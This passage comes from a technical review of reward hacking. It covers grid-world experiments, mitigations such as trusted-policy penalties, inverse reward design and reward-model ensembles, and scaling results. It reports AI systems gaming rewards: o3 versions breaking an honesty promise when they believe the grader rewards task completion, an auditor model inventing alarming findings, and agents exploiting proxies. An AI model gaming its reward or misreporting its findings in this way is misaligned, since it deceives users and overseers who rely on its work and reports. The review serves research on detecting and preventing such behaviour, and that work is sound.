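The penalised agent stopped covering dirt but still exploited the sensor to some extent. It had a cost of 1 and no covered patches, so it must have ended the episode carrying a third unit, although Osei describes the policy as free of abandonment. Discounting may explain this behaviour. The robot receives a reward of 1 as soon as it picks up dirt, while the penalty of 2 arrives on the last step. If that is at least 14 steps later, discounting shrinks the penalty to less than 1. The agent also can't observe how much time is left.

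The figures for the proxy-trained agent are inconsistent. A final count of 23 means a gain of 3, but Osei reports a total gain of 2. If 23 is right, this robot was probably carrying a third unit too.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Both agents had the shaping bonus, but the penalised one trained for 300 more episodes. Osei also describes giving it 20 scripted episodes of honest delivery, which supplied half of every training batch. The paper presents these demonstrations as part of the penalised method, although its list of settings doesn't specify which agent received them.

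The demonstrations seem to have mattered a lot. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the agent's memory, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the proxy-trained agent even though the penalty still applied. The penalty may have stopped the covering while the demonstrations taught the robot to deliver. Testing this would require training an agent for 800 episodes with the demonstrations but no penalty.

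Each result also comes from one test episode on the single layout used for training, and Osei makes no claim about other layouts. More fundamentally, Osei built the exploits into the world and so could list them. The penalty would not have covered any other trick the robot found, such as blocking the sensor.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who can't list the exploits may still have a policy that behaves acceptably. Laidlaw and colleagues, who count a policy as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than such a base policy, also propose using the base policy to prevent it. They penalise the agent for spending its time very differently from the base policy. If μ and μ_base are the two occupancy measures, scaled so that each adds up to 1, the difference is

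χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 50% there. If nothing else changes, χ² is 24.3. If the base policy never visits the state, χ² is infinite.

Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on what the base policy visits, and let σ_proxy and σ_true be the standard deviations of the two rewards there. With returns expressed as averages per step, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

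(gain in true return) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated remainder with a variance of 1 − r². The square root is the most that an agent can gain from the remainder by changing where it spends its time. If the proxy return rises by more than that, the true return must have risen too. The agent therefore maximises

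proxy return − λ × √χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²)

A closer correlation allows a weaker penalty.

Designers who train language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead. Laidlaw and colleagues object that in a long task, small changes in action can add up to large changes in where the agent ends up. Suppose an agent almost always starts in one room, leaves it for a second room with 1% probability per step and can't come back. With γ = 0.99, it spends half of its discounted time in each room. Raising the probability of leaving to 2% barely changes its behaviour on any single step, but increases the second room's share of discounted time to two thirds. If that room has a high proxy reward and a low true reward, a penalty on action probabilities will hardly discourage the change.

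Laidlaw and colleagues used a world like this to prove that a broad class of action penalties can't guarantee an improvement on the base policy. They also saw the problem in simulated diabetes treatment, where an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

### The tomato world with a penalty

In their version of the tomato world, a sprinkler tile replaces the bucket. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. KL divergence, another measure of difference, grows more slowly than χ² when the agent visits unusual states, and is only 1.6 in the example above.

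| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | 2.35 |
| Base policy | 5.86 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | 6.24 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | 6.33 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on occupancy | 6.86 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | 9.17 |
| True reward | 8.54 |

Training with the χ² penalty on occupancy even beat training on the true reward, so training on the true reward cannot have found the best policy.

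The base policy made this an easy test. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so an agent could improve on it considerably by removing the random moves. A designer who could train a base policy on the true reward would not need a proxy. In their other simulations, they built more realistic base policies by imitating existing controllers or models of human behaviour.

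They also chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't normally do. For the χ² penalty on occupancy, this probably helped only a little. In theory, λ never needs to exceed σ_proxy, which was 0.05, and at that value the agent still scored 7.99. A designer who knew nothing about the correlation could have used this value. Too weak a penalty is riskier. At λ = 0.001 the agent scored 0.60, worse than with no penalty.

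In a sparse-reward task, the base policy must already succeed some of the time. If it never reaches the goal in DoorKey, the true reward is zero in every state it visits, so the correlation is undefined, and the penalty for reaching the goal is infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues show that even when a better policy stays within familiar states, their lower bound may never rise above zero, in which case the method guards against a decline but can't guarantee an improvement.

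### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer wrote as evidence about the goal. They assume that the designer had a particular training world in mind and chose the reward because it leads to good behaviour there. A possible goal is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the world, such as grass or dirt. Let φ be the average amount of each feature that an agent encounters when it follows the written reward in the training world. Bayes' rule then gives

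P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the goal w, and β is how skilled the agent assumes the designer to be. Z(w) sums the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written, which corrects for goals under which any behaviour would score well.

"Inverse Reward Design" runs its tests in a grid-world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer forgets to account for lava when writing the reward. The test map is 5% lava, and an agent that takes the written reward literally walks through it.

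In inverse reward design, the agent can infer that the written reward is uninformative about lava. No behaviour on the training map touches lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero, and a lava weight of −10 explains the written reward as well as a weight of 0 or +10. The agent samples goals from the distribution and plans for the worst case by valuing each step according to the sampled goal that rates it lowest. If one of those goals gives lava a weight of −10, the agent will walk around the lava unless the detour loses a lot of reward.

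Another experiment modelled reward hacking. Two sensors reported the type of each cell and always agreed in training, but on the test map one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The literal agent sometimes went to the lava cells. The cautious agent couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

In the hardest version, the agent had no feature for lava and received only 50 noisy numbers per cell. It still avoided lava better than the literal agent when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. All methods did worse when the designer first ran a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

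Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If the designer happens to describe one option with zeros for all its features, its worst case is 0, and the agent will choose it unless the alternative scores above 0 under every sampled goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring each feature relative to its average in training.

### Where inverse reward design stops helping

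The cautious agent avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would like, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They also warn against expecting the method to work unless the range of possible goals includes something close to the true one. For example, if the features described terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no set of weights would express the designer's preferences.

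Inverse reward design repairs faults that appear only in a new world, which is a more serious limit for MiniGrid because many of the known exploits work in the training world itself. If a DoorKey designer pays 0.2 for every pickup, an agent following that reward repeatedly picks up and drops the key during training, and inverse reward design would treat this behaviour as evidence of what the designer wants. The drink-for-ever reward that participant P25 wrote for Booth and colleagues' experiment has the same problem. A low β weakens this false evidence but doesn't correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes.

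Two later methods collect more evidence from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have the agent ask which of several reward functions the designer prefers, choosing the questions that should reveal most about the goal. This method did substantially better than the original in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer has written separately for several environments. If one of those environments contained lava, its reward would show whether the designer wanted the agent to avoid lava.

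### Several scorers and their disagreements

When the reward comes from a learned scorer, a designer can train several scorers and treat their disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose five scorers all give honest behaviour 0.8. One of them wrongly gives an exploit 5 and the others give it 0. With λ = 0.5, the combined scores are:

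| Behaviour | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exploit | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The mean scores the exploit higher than honest behaviour, while the other two methods score it lower. But none of the three helps if all five scorers make the same mistake. This is a real possibility in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, whose scorers shared training data and differed only in their random seeds.

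The tests used language models, with a larger scorer standing in for human judgement. In PPO training, taking the lowest score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation but did not end it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model ended it with no notable loss of performance. With a single scorer, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

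Ensemble disagreement doesn't help with hand-written rewards. Every copy of a program that adds 0.2 per pickup returns the same value, so the measured uncertainty would be zero even for the bonus that causes the problem.

### Discounting uncertain rewards in a grid with traps

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applied a similar idea to grid-worlds. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value, and three simulated annotators rate the rewards. It then chooses the action with the highest

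μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average of the five estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation and σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. With Singha's settings of λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, this is simply μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h).

In the smallest world, a 6×6 grid, the agent receives 10 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per step. It also receives 4 each time it visits a trap, although these visits are bad under the true reward. An ordinary Q-learning agent visited the trap 16.2 times per 40-step episode, close to the 18 visits possible by stepping on and off it. The agent with discounted values visited it about zero times. On a 10×10 grid with three traps, Singha reports 274 visits over the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for DQN, a reduction of 93.6%. Another table in the paper gives only 10 visits for the same method, grid size and number of episodes,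 so the size of the effect is uncertain.

It is also doubtful that the agent learned the task. Its true return on the small grid was −4.0, exactly the return for taking 40 steps without reaching the goal. Its return under the proxy was 9.1, about what an agent gets by walking straight to the goal. The same behaviour can't produce both returns if the goal counts towards both. On the large grid its average reward was 1.23, whereas an agent that reaches the goal within the 80-step limit gets at least 2. Singha attributes the low reward to successful avoidance of the traps, but that doesn't account for the missing 10 points.

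The annotators helped the agent considerably because Singha made one of them five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so their disagreement marked the traps by design. Real annotators might all be fooled in the same way. But disagreement between the agent's own estimates was useful by itself. The agent visited the trap 4 times without the annotators' signal, 9 times without its own disagreement, and 13.5 times with both signals but no discounting.

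The formula also goes wrong when values are negative. If two actions each have an estimated value of −2, with total uncertainties of 0 and 1, their scores are −2 and −1, so the agent prefers the uncertain action. In a world where every step carries a penalty, most values are negative until the agent finds a reward, so the formula can encourage the risks it is meant to prevent. Subtracting the uncertainty would avoid this.

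In sparse-reward tasks, even a penalty that works as intended can cause problems, because it discourages the exploration that a novelty bonus encourages. An agent in DoorKey has no experience of the goal before its first success, and a strong penalty on uncertain actions may keep it from ever reaching the goal. Singha found that values of λ above 10 reduced exploration and lowered the final return.

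## What grid-world results show about larger systems

Solving DoorKey has no practical use, so these experiments matter mainly for what they suggest about larger systems, such as language models that write software or operate websites. The argument that the results carry over has three steps:

1. The mathematics of proxy rewards does not depend on the size of the agent or its world.
2. Larger systems also train on imperfect rewards.
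3. Larger systems should therefore fail in the same ways.

### Language models as agents with sparse rewards

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a language model by reinforcement learning fits the definition of a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete, when a test, a learned scorer or another language model grades it. This is a sparse reward, as in DoorKey. The discount factor is commonly 1, so discounting does not limit the total from small repeated rewards.

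Grid-world results don't carry over exactly to language models. A language model's text only gets longer, so the model can't loop back to an earlier state as a grid-world agent can, although it can still pad its answer if the reward favours length. Skalse and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the agent can make small changes to its behaviour in every direction. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a neural network, which has far fewer weights than there are possible texts and so can't adjust its behaviour in each state separately. But there is no reason to think that this restriction rules out only harmful changes.

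Few people dispute that larger systems train on imperfect rewards. *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour and argues that training on internet-scale data has not removed reward gaming and can make it worse. But the anecdotes were chosen for being surprising, so they can't show how common a failure is. The theorems can't show this either, because a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Karwowski and colleagues did count declines, but only for random rewards in small worlds. There is therefore reason to expect the same kinds of failure in larger systems, but not the same rates.

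### What a MiniGrid agent lacks

A critic can still object that the most worrying failures require abilities a grid-world agent lacks. Such an agent has no concept of a grader, the process that scores its behaviour, so it can't plan around one. It finds exploits only by chance during training.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting accordingly. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward. A coding model that considers cheating on a test, decides that the grader would probably notice, and writes honest code is seeking reward without hacking it. A DoorKey agent that repeatedly picks up and drops the key is, like the boat, hacking its reward without any concept of reward.

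The objection about planning needs some qualification, because *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports that agents with recurrent networks, which have a form of memory but no explicit model of the world, can show structured behaviour that resembles planning. But a MiniGrid agent could at most plan a route, because nothing it observes represents the grader.

The objection about trial and error is stronger, because a MiniGrid agent can exploit only what it has come across, while a language model can look for the grading program in its files and read it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 model did this in up to a third of attempts on some tests. Grid-world experiments may therefore understate how quickly a capable system finds the faults in its reward.

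### Larger networks and lower true rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents game their rewards more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood-sugar control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them with a separate true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the number of weights in the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain network size.

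In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which let the more numerous cars on the highway drive faster. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped cars made no progress.

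Two of the five declines depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored lower on the true reward because it also penalised the political damage from acting before the danger was visible. In blood-sugar control, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. A designer who cared mainly about health would probably prefer the larger networks in both cases. The three traffic cases are clearer examples of gaming.

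Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored higher.

If an agent's behaviour can decline suddenly as it becomes more capable, good behaviour by a small agent under some reward is poor evidence that a larger agent will behave well under it. A designer can use a grid-world to find a fault in a reward, but not to show that the reward is safe. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report did worse than guessing, or only slightly better, on at least one of five tasks.

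Later work partly supports the finding. The NetHack agents found the hallucination trick only after a learned scorer had made them good enough at surviving. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. But in Çağatan and Zhao's text version of the boat race, a large untrained model drove proper laps while smaller trained models went back and forth. Greater capability helps a system find exploits, but it can also help the system understand what the designer meant.

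### Models that side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, which say that the grader prefers one thing and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second set of documents swaps the two preferences.
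2. They train one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each follows the grader's supposed preference.

The two parties' preferences must conflict, because a model that reads only that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short coding tasks, it identified the right party each time.

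They then applied it to an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
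|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader on style.

A MiniGrid experiment can't show this, because the two copies differed only in what they had read about the grader. To make a DoorKey agent pursue a different bonus, the designer has to change the reward and retrain it.

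The result also suggests that a fix for goal misgeneralisation in grid-worlds may not work in larger systems. Agents trained by Abdel Sadek and colleagues learned to seek the cheese instead of the corner once enough training levels put the two in different places. But a model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward on every training task, so adding more tasks doesn't penalise it. On tasks where the grader is wrong, this model would behave differently from one that does what its developers want, but training would reward the model that predicts the grader.

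How widely the finding applies is uncertain. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or something specific to o3's training may have caused the effect. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks models in general now tend to become reward-seekers, but these two experiments don't establish that.

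### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a policy small enough to write out as a table. The reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, but a second property, the trait, was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the researchers' equation reproduced these changes.

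Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A model that trains for a million episodes on one task has a million chances to learn a trick that works only there. If the episodes are spread over 1,000 tasks, it has only 1,000 chances to learn each such trick, but it can still practise working out what the grader rewards in all million episodes. The toy model assumes that this habit raises reward on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. However, following instructions is also a general habit, so varied training might strengthen that too.

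Researchers can't test the prediction with an agent trained only on DoorKey, since the agent has one task and no information about what the reward is for. They could run a crude test with a large family of grid-worlds, each with a sign showing which object earns the reward. They could then see whether more varied training makes agents more likely to follow the sign.

### Partial credit for a web agent

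Language-model agents also exploit rewards meant to guide them towards success. Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *WorkForceAgent-R1*, trained models to operate workplace websites. At each step the model sees a web page and its own earlier actions, writes some reasoning and gives an action such as `click('a324')`, where a324 identifies an element on the page. The standard reward has three parts:

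- 0.1 for the correct format
- 1 for the correct action, or 0.1 if only the type of action is right
- −0.9 for writing anything after the end of the action

Zhuang and colleagues call this reward sparse, although it includes some partial credit. They compared it with a dense reward based on how closely the text of the model's action resembled that of the correct action. With the dense reward, the average reward quickly reached about 0.6 and then fluctuated widely, while the model's responses shrank to almost nothing. The model had learned to repeat `click('a324')`, the most common action in its prompts.

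This earned partial credit because most click actions are written with nearly the same characters. A click on an element whose three digits are all wrong still matches 10 of the 13 characters in the correct action. Under the standard reward, that click earns 0.2 and the correct one earns 1.1.

The dense reward resembles a bonus for picking up the key in DoorKey, since both give credit for something that usually accompanies success but is much easier to do. However, Zhuang and colleagues trained the model on each step as a separate problem, so it had no state to return to and could not accumulate reward within an episode. The stock click earned partial credit only once per problem.

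The correct action would always have earned more than the stock click. Judged by comparing its reward with that of a scripted solution, the model failed to learn the task and did not game the reward, although Zhuang and colleagues call its behaviour reward hacking. The closest parallel in DoorKey is a bonus too small to change the best policy but large enough to keep the agent from finding that policy. The training algorithm probably made the model's failure worse. It compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so it has nothing to reinforce once every answer is the stock click.

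Potential-based shaping would not have helped. In a one-step problem, the bonus is −Φ(s) whatever the agent does, so it can't guide the agent towards the right action.

Partial credit can also work well. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared an all-or-nothing reward for exact answers with rewards that gave partial credit. In two of three sets of runs, partial credit combined with a format reward did best on held-out questions. In the third, partial credit alone achieved the highest accuracy, rising from 9.2% before training to 35.2%. But in one run, accuracy collapsed between steps 130 and 190. Partial credit may have been safer here than for clicks because a stock answer would rarely resemble the correct answer to a factual question.

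Binary rewards can fail too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, the model learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they switched to a binary reward on models with planted behaviours, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better.

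### What small worlds are good for

A computer can calculate the best policy in a small grid-world exactly, so researchers can tell whether a reward makes the wrong behaviour best or only makes the right behaviour hard to find. They cannot check this the same way for a system like o3, because no one can calculate the best policy for it.

In a grid-world, researchers can also write the true reward themselves and measure exactly how much of it an agent loses by optimising a proxy. Anything similar is harder to get with language models. Højmark and colleagues had to train three models just to check their method against a known answer, and even then they knew only which party each model was meant to please.

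Grid-world experiments also take so little compute that researchers can repeat them many times. Booth and colleagues could compare thousands of rewards, whereas the o3 results come from a single training run. Repeating an experiment can show that a good result was due to luck, as it did for Wang and colleagues' refined rewards on KeyCorridor.
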